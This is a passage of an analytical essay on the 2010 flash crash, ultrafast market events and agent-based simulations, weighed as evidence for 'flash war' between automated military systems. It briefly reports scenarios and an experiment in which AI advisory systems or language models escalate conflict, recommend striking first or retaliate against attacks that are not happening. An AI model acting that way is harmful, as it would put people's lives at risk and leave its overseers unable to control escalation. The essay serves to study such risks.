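# Algorithmic flash crashes as models for interacting military automation

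## What is a flash crash, and what is a flash war?

A flash crash is a large, fast fall in price that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one happened in the United States on 6 May 2010, when the main share indices lost about nine per cent and regained nearly all of it within 36 minutes (Chiodo and Müller, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, 2025). A flash war is a hypothetical escalation between automated forces that neither side chose and that happens too fast for people to stop. If rival trading programs can drive a price down before anyone steps in, rival weapons, cyber defences and jammers might drive two countries into a war in the same way.

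Regulators investigated the 2010 flash crash, and economists have studied it ever since. No one has studied the flash war in this way, and most writing about it consists of arguments by analogy, plus a few invented scenarios.

### What one large order does to a price

Modern exchanges mostly match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The table shows the offers to buy an imaginary share that last traded at $100.00.

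| Offer to buy at | Shares wanted | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 200 | 200 |
| $99.90 | 300 | 500 |
| $99.70 | 300 | 800 |
| $99.20 | 400 | 1,200 |
| $97.00 | 500 | 1,700 |

Someone who sells 150 shares gets $100.00 for each of them, and the price doesn't change. Someone who sells 1,500 at once, at whatever prices are available in the book, uses up the first four lines and takes 300 shares from the fifth. That seller receives an average of $99.11 a share, but the last trade took place at $97.00, which is now the price on everyone's screen. The price has fallen three per cent although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Ten orders of 150, spaced so that new offers to buy could replace the old ones, might have left the price close to $100.

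Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. In the table, it is a few hundred shares. It can vanish because traders can cancel an offer at any time before someone accepts it. How much liquidity remains when prices start to fall therefore depends on who placed the offers and how those traders react.

Some of them are market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and who limit how much stock they hold. A market maker might bid $99.90 and ask $100.10, and earn the 20-cent difference whenever a buyer and a seller both turn up. After a long run of sellers, the market maker holds more shares than it wants, so it lowers its bids, sells the shares on or stops bidding. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. Many of them work as market makers. Their computers stand right next to the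 exchanges' machines, according to a 2009 New York Times report quoted in Scientific American's *A "Futurehunter" Examines the Dangers of Stock Trading*.

A fundamental trader is slower, and buys when the price is below an estimate of the share's value and sells when it is above. Someone who thinks a share is worth $100 sees a bargain at $97, and enough such buyers will push the price back up. But they first have to notice the fall and check that bad news didn't cause it, which takes minutes, while a program can withdraw its offers in milliseconds. The price can fall a long way before these buyers arrive, and it can recover once they do.

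Researchers cannot rerun a real crash without the high-frequency traders to see what changes, so they use agent-based models, simulations in which many separate actors follow stated rules and the overall outcome emerges from their interaction. For a market, the researcher writes a rule for each kind of trader. A simulated market maker, for example, might quote on both sides and stop buying once it holds 1,000 shares. The researcher lets a few hundred traders send orders to a simulated order book, watches the price, then changes one rule and runs the simulation again. The program does not script a crash, so any crash that appears comes from the way the traders react to each other. In principle the same method would work for radars, missile batteries and jammers, but the modeller would have to guess the enemy's rules.

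### How the comparison reached military debate

The phrase "flash war" was in print by April 2015, when Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* appeared during a week in which diplomats in Geneva were debating autonomous weapons. In the article's one detailed scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's computer networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's infrastructure without waiting for anyone's approval, and A's defences respond in kind. As the attacks accumulate, they cross preset thresholds that extend the retaliation to new networks. Even officials who notice early can't safely stop, because whichever country stops first leaves itself exposed to the other. The scenario is coherent, but it depends on both countries letting their defences hit back automatically. According to the article, such "hacking back" was neither American policy at the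 time nor expected to become so.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gave the comparison a theoretical basis in his February 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He starts from Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that some systems are so complex, and pass failures from part to part so quickly, that serious accidents become inevitable over a long enough time. Scharre adds that military systems also face adversaries who are trying to make them fail, whereas everyone in a nuclear power station wants it to run safely. He spends about two pages on the 2010 crash to show how rivalry affects automated systems. Competitors keep their algorithms secret, which is dangerous because nobody can test beforehand how two of them will interact. But an algorithm that competitors can predict is also dangerous, because they can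 exploit it. This reasoning seems to apply to any contest between secret programs, and it does not depend on the details of the crash.

The idea reached a wider public in 2018. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second*, in Foreign Policy, moves from flash crashes to flash war within a paragraph and notes that battlefields lack the circuit breakers (rules that automatically halt or limit trading when prices move too far too fast) that now protect exchanges. His book of the same year, *Army of None*, has a part titled "Flash War". A reviewer for AI and Faith singled out its chapter on high-frequency trading, a field that resembles autonomous weapons in being fast, adversarial and hard to control. The book also limits the comparison, because forces that fight with physical weapons operate on a timescale closer to that of humans. In Europe, *Flash Wars*, from the think tank the European Council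 on Foreign Relations (ECFR), described the same chain, in which one automated system reacts to another and sets off a third.

Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), used the phrase for something rather different in *The Machine Beneath*, published in the military journal PRISM. Their fictional "flash war" begins in May 2024, when a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel in the South China Sea at 04:35 and the Chinese vessel sinks. China has connected its AI advisory system directly to logistics, cyber and space systems, which start preparing on their own. The American advisory system flags these preparations as a possible attack and recommends a show of force. The Chinese system flags the show of force as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 05:20, and by 06:24 the two countries have fought a limited nuclear war.

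In this story, leaders on both sides approve every lethal step. They have a few minutes to think, and they follow the advice because it has been right before. The officers' point is that requiring a person to authorise each attack would not have prevented the war. The timings are invented, so they are not evidence of how fast a real crisis would move.

Writers on AI risk took up the comparison later, mostly in a few lines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives it one paragraph and a short story in which a system retaliates against an attack that is not happening. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the 2010 crash as the standard example of a feedback loop between programs, and mentions battlefields alongside financial markets and power grids. Chiodo and Müller mention military escalation in passing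 as an example of what they call an algorithmic collision, in which two procedures that are sound on their own produce a bad result when they interact. They illustrate this with a dinner where the host thinks it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thinks it rude to leave food on the plate, so the host keeps serving and the guest keeps eating until someone explains.

### Three claims in one

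The warning about flash war combines three claims:

1. Machines act before people can intervene.
2. Their interaction yields results that no designer intended.
3. Those results escalate instead of fading.

Each can be true where the others are false, as the stock examples in this literature show. In 2011, two booksellers used programs to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, by Defense One's figures (Chiodo and Müller print 0.9963), and the other at about 1.27 times. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by roughly 1.27, ten rounds multiplied it by more than ten, and the book ended up on offer for over $23 million. Neither seller intended this, and the price certainly escalated. But the programs repriced only once a day, and nobody looked during the weeks when people could have stepped in.

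The price exploded because the loop gain was above 1. Loop gain is the engineering term for the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each time it passes through both sides' responses. Above 1 the disturbance grows, and below 1 it dies out. If the more expensive seller had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27 per cent, the price would have drifted slowly down, even with the same two programs running at the same pace. When the gain is above 1, the speed of the responses determines how long people have to react.

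By contrast, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 through a fault in its own system. As Chiodo and Müller recount, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the firm's servers, and the system kept repeating orders that it had already filled. It did something that no one had designed, faster than its owners could stop it, but the loss did not depend on a rival program's response. Defense One, the CNAS report and Hendrycks and colleagues all mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm of American missiles to be false. His case involved a single faulty warning system and a man with a few minutes to decide. It is a good argument for keeping people in the chain of command but little evidence of what two automated forces would do to each other.

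The 2010 crash supports the claim of escalation least, because prices recovered. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the quick recovery and reply that the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. Their reply is about how much harm a spiral could do, and it leaves open whether the spiral would keep growing. Automatic retaliation on both sides is enough to keep a loop running, but whether each attack is larger than the last depends on the rules in the two systems, which these writers at most sketch.

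The most developed attempt to fill this gap is the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer, a mathematician who used to work in finance and a former bond trader who teaches military ethics. They suggest that a system built to maximise the chance of winning may find escalation the best move at every step, much as an investor may be right to sell in a falling market even though everyone's selling makes the fall worse. They also argue that human intervention can make a crisis worse, citing the investors who deepened the 2010 crash by selling out. The incentive they describe is plausible, but they cannot say how strong it is. They urge the Pentagon to build simulations of escalation but do not offer one themselves.

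Modelling is lacking across the field. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) observed that the effect of autonomous weapons on peace between states had received little systematic attention. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on destabilising dynamics had mostly studied "small, abstract games" with simple AI systems. They report one experiment closer to the subject, in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight simulated nations and found that all five models tested showed some escalation. But choosing a nation's policy is very different from operating air defences that react in fractions of a second.

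The same writers disagree about what caused the 2010 crash. Defense One starts with a mutual fund's program that sold too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency algorithms the main drivers, while Hammond and colleagues cite later studies finding that the algorithms made the crash worse but did not cause it. Chiodo and Müller include the role of a trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel, and CNAS suspects that several factors combined. The cause matters to anyone reasoning from markets to war because each explanation has a different military counterpart. A careless seller corresponds to a commander with a badly configured system, a problem that better testing might fix. A manipulator corresponds to an enemy who has learned how to set off the other side's defences. The crash resembles the flash war these writers fear, in which both systems work as designed,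 only if the trading algorithms' reactions to one another caused most of the damage.

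## What happened in the crash of 2010 and in thousands of smaller ones?

The two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash of 6 May 2010 to a futures contract called the E-mini. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and investors who own shares often sell it to protect themselves against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. All E-mini trading goes through one electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so the exchange's records cover every purchase and sale. American shares trade on many exchanges, and no single record of all those trades existed at the time.

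### Thirteen minutes of selling

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The market was already unusually volatile, and buy orders were thinning out. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the program aimed to sell at nine per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a single day that year.

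At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and fundamental traders. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price was dropping fast. At 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than one per cent of the number at the start of the day.

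At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and these orders now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled some of the day's trades.

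### Why tying sales to volume closed a loop

Because the program sold nine per cent of volume, it slowed down when trading was quiet and sped up when trading was busy. High-frequency traders who bought some of the fund's contracts did not want to keep them, and sold them within seconds to other fast traders who did not want them either. This hot-potato trading raised volume without absorbing any of the selling, so the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a short commentary on the regulators' findings, attributed the whole crash to this feedback alone.

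A simple calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose that all other business in the market comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *x* contracts in one minute, then in the next minute it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × *x*).

The loop gain is therefore 0.09 × *m*. If nobody passes the contracts on (*m* = 1), the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it settles at about 1,640, and at ten times it reaches 9,000. At twelve times or more, the gain is above 1, and the program keeps accelerating until it runs out of contracts or buyers.

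Those figures are invented, but real ones give an idea of the scale. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that traders exchanged an average of about 99 E-minis a second on the three days before the crash. At nine per cent of that volume, the program would have sold roughly 530 contracts a minute, or about 7,000 in 13 minutes, but it sold 35,000 in that time. The loop probably explains only part of the difference, since traders were nervous that day and total volume was more than double the usual amount.

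Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, concluded that high volume in a volatile market is not a reliable sign of liquidity. He said in remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that, to absorb the fund's order, the market had to find buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds. This also weakens the defence that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. Buyers resold many of those 5.7 million almost at once, and the order was huge compared with the number that anyone wanted to keep.

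### What the high-frequency traders did

In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers mainly blamed the crash on an overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading, according to slides from an early presentation of the Kirilenko study, *The Flash Crash*.

To check this, Kirilenko and his co-authors used the exchange's audit trail, a time-stamped record of who did what, which covered more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They picked out the accounts that traded heavily on the first three days but never held much. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for about 34 per cent of all trading before the crash.

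During the fall, fundamental sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, leaving a gap that Kirilenko and colleagues put at 33,944. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Even at those maximums, the two groups could have covered only a sixth of the gap. Traders who could hold more took most of the rest, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time. The gap is also close to the 35,000 contracts that the program had sold by then. Without the program, buying and selling might have nearly balanced, although some of the buyers presumably bought only because the price had fallen.

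Both groups of intermediaries bought as the price dropped. Then, shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts at whatever price they could get, and the price fell much further. The market makers kept their contracts until after the pause.

The high-frequency traders apparently reacted to the crash as they did to any other price move. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in these traders' holdings in each second with the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. On ordinary days the traders bought when the price was rising and for a few seconds afterwards, and sold when it was falling. While prices fell on 6 May, only one of the estimated relationships between holdings and price differed significantly from usual, and a joint test of all of them showed no change. The same test did show a change for the market makers.

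This does not fully clear the high-frequency traders, because their ordinary behaviour could still make a crash worse. They normally accounted for 34 per cent of the sales to standing offers at the best price. When the price dropped a step, though, they made 55 per cent of the last 100 such sales at the old price and only 15 per cent of the first 100 at the new one. They were good at taking the last offers before a price disappeared. This does little harm when new offers arrive straight away, but when offers are vanishing it can clear one price after another. According to Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, an earlier version of the study concluded that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse through their responses to the heavy selling.

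The audit trail records completed trades, so it does not show offers that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them, even though the disappearance of offers was central to the regulators' account. Kirilenko and colleagues also warn that their comparison cannot separate cause from effect, since prices and holdings influence each other. The study is not independent confirmation of the official report, because all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based part of their account on an early version of this analysis.

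The limited holdings fit a theory of crashes that does not depend on computers. In a model by the economists Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, standing ready to buy at all times costs money, so market makers keep less capacity than they would need to absorb a sudden rush of sales. Prices then have to fall a long way before anyone will buy the surplus, even without bad news.

### Doubts about the official account

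Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the data firm Nanex, rejected the regulators' explanation and told Euromoney that the fund's program was a red herring. He blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the offers to buy at ten price levels. He said that shares and funds linked to the index then had to be repriced all at once, which produced more data than the systems processing it could handle. The exchange does not publish who is behind each trade, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether a single trader was responsible.

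Nanex also argued that the fund's program never pushed the price down, because it posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them. The program seems to have done this with half of its orders. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) studied the program's trades and found that the other half sold immediately at the best price available.

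Nanex also observed, more convincingly, that most of the fund's sales came after the price had reached its lowest point. This matches the regulators' figures, which show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused. The program kept selling while the price rose, so its selling was not enough to cause a crash by itself, and the supply of willing buyers must have mattered at least as much.

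Menkveld and Yueshen suggest why buyers were so scarce. SPY, an exchange-traded fund in the stock market, tracks the same index as the E-mini. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together, so someone who sells E-minis also draws on the buyers of SPY. If this link breaks, the seller has only the buyers of E-minis. Menkveld and Yueshen think this happened during the crash, though they call their evidence "suggestive". Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012) likewise found that the fragmentation of trading among many venues helps explain the most extreme price moves that day. If these economists are right, the crash was partly due to too little interaction between automated traders, because the trading that usually spreads a shock across markets had stopped.

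Most of these explanations can be true together, and so can the American government's later charge that a trader, Navinder Sarao, had been spoofing. A large seller, fast traders who could take on little more stock, and a broken link between markets would each have made the others' effects worse. The size of the order and the intermediaries' small holdings come from account records, but the broken link and the overloaded data systems are inferred from less complete evidence.

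### Crashes that last less than two seconds

After the crash, Nanex searched its records for smaller ones and found thousands. They are called ultrafast extreme events, defined as one-way price moves of more than 0.8 per cent over at least ten trades in less than 1.5 seconds. Many writers call them mini flash crashes, which is misleading because about half are upward jumps and the definition does not require the price to come back.

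In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues reported the largest count, 18,520 sudden price drops and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. Drops became much more frequent at durations below roughly 650 milliseconds, and spikes below roughly 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that he is in trouble, according to *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami's announcement of the published study. Johnson's team concluded that markets enter a machine-only phase below this threshold.

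Johnson's team argues that an algorithm has to be simple to be this fast. Simple algorithms have only a few strategies, so many of them are likely to choose the same one at the same moment, and the resulting crowd of buyers or sellers moves the price. The team built a mathematical model of such crowds. Johnson also suggested that this understanding could help with cyber-attacks and cyber-warfare, but all the events the team studied were in stock markets.

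The events happened too fast for people to intervene, but their speed does not show that several algorithms were reacting to each other, because one large order can also run through a thin order book in a few milliseconds. Telling the two apart requires looking at how the price moved within each event.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked for mini flash crashes in the shares of S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008. They found 5,529 events, some upward and some downward, and measured the largest single jump in the best available price during each. A big jump should come from one large order, which a person could also have sent, rather than from many small orders sent by fast algorithms. In 40 per cent of the downward events and 45 per cent of the upward ones, a single order moved the price by at least 0.8 per cent, enough on its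 own to meet the price-change part of the definition of a mini flash crash.

Their stronger headline claim is that one order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of events. This figure is based on jumps of 0.5 per cent or more, which occurred in 57 per cent of the downward events and 60 per cent of the upward ones. But the average event moved the price by about 1.4 or 1.5 per cent, so a jump of 0.5 per cent could be only a third of the change. The data also recorded time only to the nearest second, and the researchers had to extend the time limit to two seconds. Their lower figures of 40 and 45 per cent are safer.

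Golub and colleagues had earlier blamed the order-routing rules. American regulation protects the best price displayed on each exchange, so an exchange usually has to forward an order if another exchange shows a better price. A trader in a hurry can avoid this with an intermarket sweep order, which the exchange executes at once, but the trader must also send orders to the other exchanges, large enough to use up the offers at the best price displayed on each. The rule does not protect the offers behind those best prices, so the rest of the order can be filled at much worse prices on a single exchange while better offers go unused elsewhere.

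This seems to have happened to Goldman Sachs on 7 October 2008. Its shares lost 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately regained it. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep-order mark. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events and attributed 68 per cent of them to sweep orders. They could not classify another 28 per cent. Across all the events, 87 per cent of trades bore the mark, whereas sweep orders made up 32 per cent of trading volume during the crash of 6 May 2010, by an estimate they cite. Sweep orders are clearly involved in many of these events, but the mark shows only the type of order, not who sent it. Several algorithms sending sweep orders at the same moment would leave much the same trace.

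### Thin markets

Whether an order counts as large depends on the other orders in the book. Braun and colleagues compared Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, with Apple, which had nine. Apple's order book was densely filled, while Goldman's had many prices with no orders. Financial companies averaged 33 events each over the two years, compared with three for makers of everyday goods, and the number of events surged when the financial crisis broke in September and October 2008.

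Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) reached a similar view in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, using far more precise timestamps. In 100 frequently traded American stocks, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. On average, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before an event began, a sign that liquidity was already falling. The biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, so they did not require a giant order. Most events occurred just after the market opened at 9:30 or just after it closed at 4:00, when traders are still placing offers or already withdrawing them.

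Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that many events start with a brief gap in the order book. Traders cancel their offers, and the next order trades at a price far from the last one. Both algorithms and people can cancel offers, so this explanation doesn't depend much on which of them did. Trading was also sparse around most events, which left little opportunity for fast programs to trigger one another. But the researchers did not have the full order book, so they could not observe the cancellations directly. They call for studies that do, and they do not rule out other causes.

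Some events look less like accidents caused by a shortage of orders for one share. Braun and colleagues found eight downward events that occurred within one second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, in the shares of six energy companies and on four exchanges. One order for one company's shares cannot explain that. The companies' shares may have reacted to the same news, an investor may have sold a basket of energy shares, or algorithms may have passed the shock from one share to the next. Such clusters were uncommon, as 91 per cent of the seconds that contained an event contained only one.

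Prices also varied in how much they recovered after the events. A quarter of the events that Braun and colleagues studied had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30 per cent had recovered less than a fifth of the move even after many more trades. Only about two per cent of the events were falls followed immediately by a further fall. This is evidence against runaway escalation, but it is weak because the researchers excluded moves that took longer than two seconds, which could include a lasting spiral.

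### Comparing the counts

The samples in these studies differ in which shares they cover, for how long and in what kind of market, so comparing them does not establish that the events became rarer after 2011 and then tripled between 2014 and 2021.

| Study | Shares and period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Many American shares, January 2006 to February 2011 | 18,520 |
| Golub and colleagues | American share markets, September to November 2008 and May 2010 | 5,140 |
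| Braun and colleagues | S&P 500 companies traded throughout 2007 and 2008 | 5,529 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 frequently traded shares, 2014 | 526 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 frequently traded shares, 2021 | 1,461 |

Golub and colleagues chose the months with the most events, which were also months of panic. The two samples of Henrichs and colleagues have only 81 companies in common. Of the 1,461 events in 2021, 444 happened in one stock, American Airlines, on 28 January, during a short squeeze. In a short squeeze, rising prices force investors who had bet on a fall to buy. Without those 444 events, the total for 2021 is 1,017, about twice the number for 2014.

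A fairer comparison is the number of events per company per year, with the same two-second limit for all. That number was about 5.8 in 2007 and 2008, 5.9 in 2014 and 15.6 in 2021. The first two figures are probably close by coincidence, since the first period includes a financial crisis and the 2014 sample contains only the most liquid shares, which should have fewer events.

### How much of this was interaction?

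None of the four teams that studied ultrafast events could see who had placed the orders, so they inferred the kind of trading from how the price moved. In at least two-fifths of the events that Braun and colleagues found, one order meeting a thin market was enough to produce a move of the required size. Golub and colleagues' 68 per cent is similar evidence if most of those sweeps came from single traders. The remaining events may have involved algorithms reacting to one another, but nobody has shown that they did. Johnson's crowds fit the number and speed of the events but have not yet been observed in any of them.

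The two causes are also less distinct than these percentages suggest, because a thin order book can itself result from the kind of interaction that worries military writers. A hundred programs, for example, may have just withdrawn their offers after noticing that others were doing so. Trade data look the same in that case as when few people are interested in a share at four in the afternoon.

The case for interaction is much stronger for the 2010 crash, for which account records exist. Fast traders passed contracts among themselves, the fund's program sold more in response to the resulting volume, and the high-frequency traders then sold part of their holdings into a falling market. But it took a $4.1 billion order on an already bad day to set this off, and the buyers came back within minutes. The thousands of smaller events are weak evidence that automated systems regularly drive each other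 into a spiral. The better evidence comes from a single afternoon, when the programs' reactions made a large shock considerably worse but did not create it.

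## What do simulated markets show about how crashes start?

Agent-based models can suggest how far the price would have fallen in the 2010 crash if the fund had sold more slowly, or if the fast traders had been willing to hold more contracts. The records of the crash cannot show this. Four such models, published between 2014 and 2024, all produce flash crashes, but in different ways.

### Traders, rules and clocks

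Besides its rule, each simulated trader has a clock that sets how often it acts. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) takes most of the settings in this table from a 2012 model by Paddrik and co-authors. Those settings are based on what Kirilenko's team found in the accounts of real E-mini traders.

| Trader | Number | Acts on average every | Largest holding | Reacts to |
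|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trader | 6,500 | 2 hours | no limit | nothing |
| Fundamental buyer or seller | 2,500 | 1 minute | no limit | strong one-way price moves |
| Opportunistic trader | 1,600 | 2 minutes | 120 | a random signal |
| Market maker | 320 | 20 seconds | 120 | strong one-way price moves |
| High-frequency trader | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 120 | imbalance between offers to buy and to sell |
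| Distressed seller | 1 or more | 10 seconds | no limit | recent trading volume |

The distressed seller represents the mutual fund. A high-frequency trader acts about 170 times a minute, while a fundamental trader acts once.

The simulation divides the trading day into short steps. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) uses steps of 100 milliseconds, or 324,000 in a nine-hour day. In each step, every simulated trader calculates how much to trade from the latest prices, then draws a random number to decide whether to send an order. The simulated exchange matches orders by price and then by time of arrival, as a real exchange does, and publishes the new order book.

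The rules themselves are short. If *V* is the estimated value of a contract and *P* its price, the total demand of Gao's fundamental traders is

*a*(*V* − *P*) + *b*(*V* − *P*)³.

These traders buy little when the price falls slightly, but their buying rises steeply as the fall grows. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used for the 2010 crash (*a* = 0.139, *b* = 0.456), they buy more than six times as much when the gap between value and price doubles from 1 to 2.

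Nobody can observe *a* and *b* directly, so the modellers must calibrate them by choosing values that make simulated prices resemble real ones. Gao and colleagues used E-mini order books from 3 to 6 May 2010 and searched for the best combination of seven settings. They compared real and simulated prices on how common extreme moves are, how much the price varies, whether one move predicts the next, and whether large moves cluster. These are features of ordinary trading, so a model can match them and still simulate crashes inaccurately.

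Finally, the modellers add a shock, such as a large seller, and run the simulation many times, because the random numbers make every run different. Paulin and colleagues tried 77 combinations of the seller's order size and the time between orders, with 100 runs of each. They counted a crash whenever the price fell by more than five per cent in five minutes. Crashes became more likely as the orders got bigger and more frequent. For any interval between orders, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size.

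### When market makers run out of room

A small example shows why a market can absorb selling for a while and then suddenly fail. Suppose a fund sells 100 contracts a minute and slow buyers take 60 of them. Four market makers buy the other 40, and each can hold 30 more contracts. Together they have room for 120, so they are full after three minutes. Until then the price barely moves, because every contract has a buyer. In the fourth minute, 40 contracts have no buyer, and the price has to fall until the slow buyers want 100 a minute instead of 60.

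The price has to fall further if the market makers, once they reach their holding limits, also sell what they hold. The fund's 100 contracts and the makers' 120 then reach the market in the same minute, while the slow buyers still want only 60. That leaves 160 contracts without buyers instead of 40.

In a version with hot-potato trading, every contract the makers buy from the fund changes hands among them five more times within the minute. This doesn't let the makers hold more contracts, but it raises volume, which makes the fund sell more if its program sells ten per cent of the previous minute's volume. The market's other business is set at 900 contracts a minute, so that the program starts at 100 as before.

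| Minute | Fund sells (no passing) | Makers hold | Fund sells (with passing) | Makers hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 120, full at the end | 132 | 120, full after 17 seconds |

Passing 40 contracts five times in the first minute raises volume from 1,000 to 1,200, so the program sells 120 in the second minute. The makers reach their inventory limits about 43 seconds earlier than they would without the passing.

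The loop gain in this example is only 0.6, a tenth of the six trades that follow from each contract sold. If the market makers had unlimited capacity, the program's selling would level off at 150 contracts a minute. Steady selling is therefore enough to cause a crash, even with a loop gain below 1, if it continues until the makers' capacity runs out. The hot-potato trading only makes that happen sooner.

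Gao and colleagues built this mechanism into a simulated E-mini market with 20 market makers and 30 fundamental traders. It also has 60 momentum traders, which buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen, and 30 noise traders, which buy and sell at random. A market maker that reaches its limit of 7,000 contracts cancels all its offers and sells until it has about 100 contracts left. It returns to the market about 20 minutes after it was last at its limit.

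At 2:30 p.m. on the simulated 6 May, a seller begins selling 120,000 contracts under the same nine per cent rule as the real fund. For almost 11 minutes the market makers buy, and the price slips by 2.6 per cent. At 2:40:50 many of them reach their limits and start to sell, partly to other makers, who then reach their own limits. The price falls another 4.2 per cent in 90 seconds, and for about half a minute nobody offers to buy. By then the price is so low that the fundamental traders buy heavily. The price hovers for a minute and then starts to rise, although the seller doesn't finish until about 2:47.

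The team then changed one setting at a time and recorded the median crash size over repeated runs. Raising the makers' limit made the crash worse up to about 8,000 contracts each, and milder beyond that. The small example behaves the same way. If each of the four makers had room for 60 contracts instead of 30, they would reach their limits after six minutes instead of three, but would then have 240 contracts to sell instead of 120. If the fund had only 500 contracts to sell, though, it would finish after five minutes, when the makers held 200, and they would never have to sell in a hurry.

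Gao and colleagues believe that real market makers are on the rising part of this curve, because all of them have limits of some kind, and suggest that regulators could cap how much each may hold. But the existence of limits does not establish where the peak lies in a real market. If the real limits are above the peak, a cap somewhat below them would make crashes worse.

The crash grew as the seller's target rose from very low levels to five per cent of volume. Above five per cent, the size of the crash hardly changed, because at a low enough price the fundamental traders bought everything the seller had. If the model is right, the fund would have gained little by aiming for six per cent instead of nine.

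### Fast sellers and slow buyers

In Gao's model, a market maker can act at every step, but a fundamental trader can act only once every 100 steps, or ten seconds. When the team let fundamental traders act as often as market makers, the crash shrank to a small dip. This fits the explanation that the price falls too fast for fundamental traders to step in and stop it.

But the experiment changed how much traders could buy as well as how fast they acted. Each order is for 100 contracts, however often a trader acts, so a fundamental trader with 100 times as many chances to buy can also buy far more in total, and nothing in the published rules corrects for this. The dip may be small because the buyers were quicker or because they bought much more, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

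*The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England working paper by Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), is also mainly about speed. Their model has only five traders: two market makers, a fundamental trader, a momentum trader and a noise trader. No one has a large holding to sell, but the noise trader's orders vary at random and are occasionally large. Both market makers lower their prices after a run of selling. When the price has moved sharply, they also offer to trade less and widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, since whoever is selling might know something they don't.

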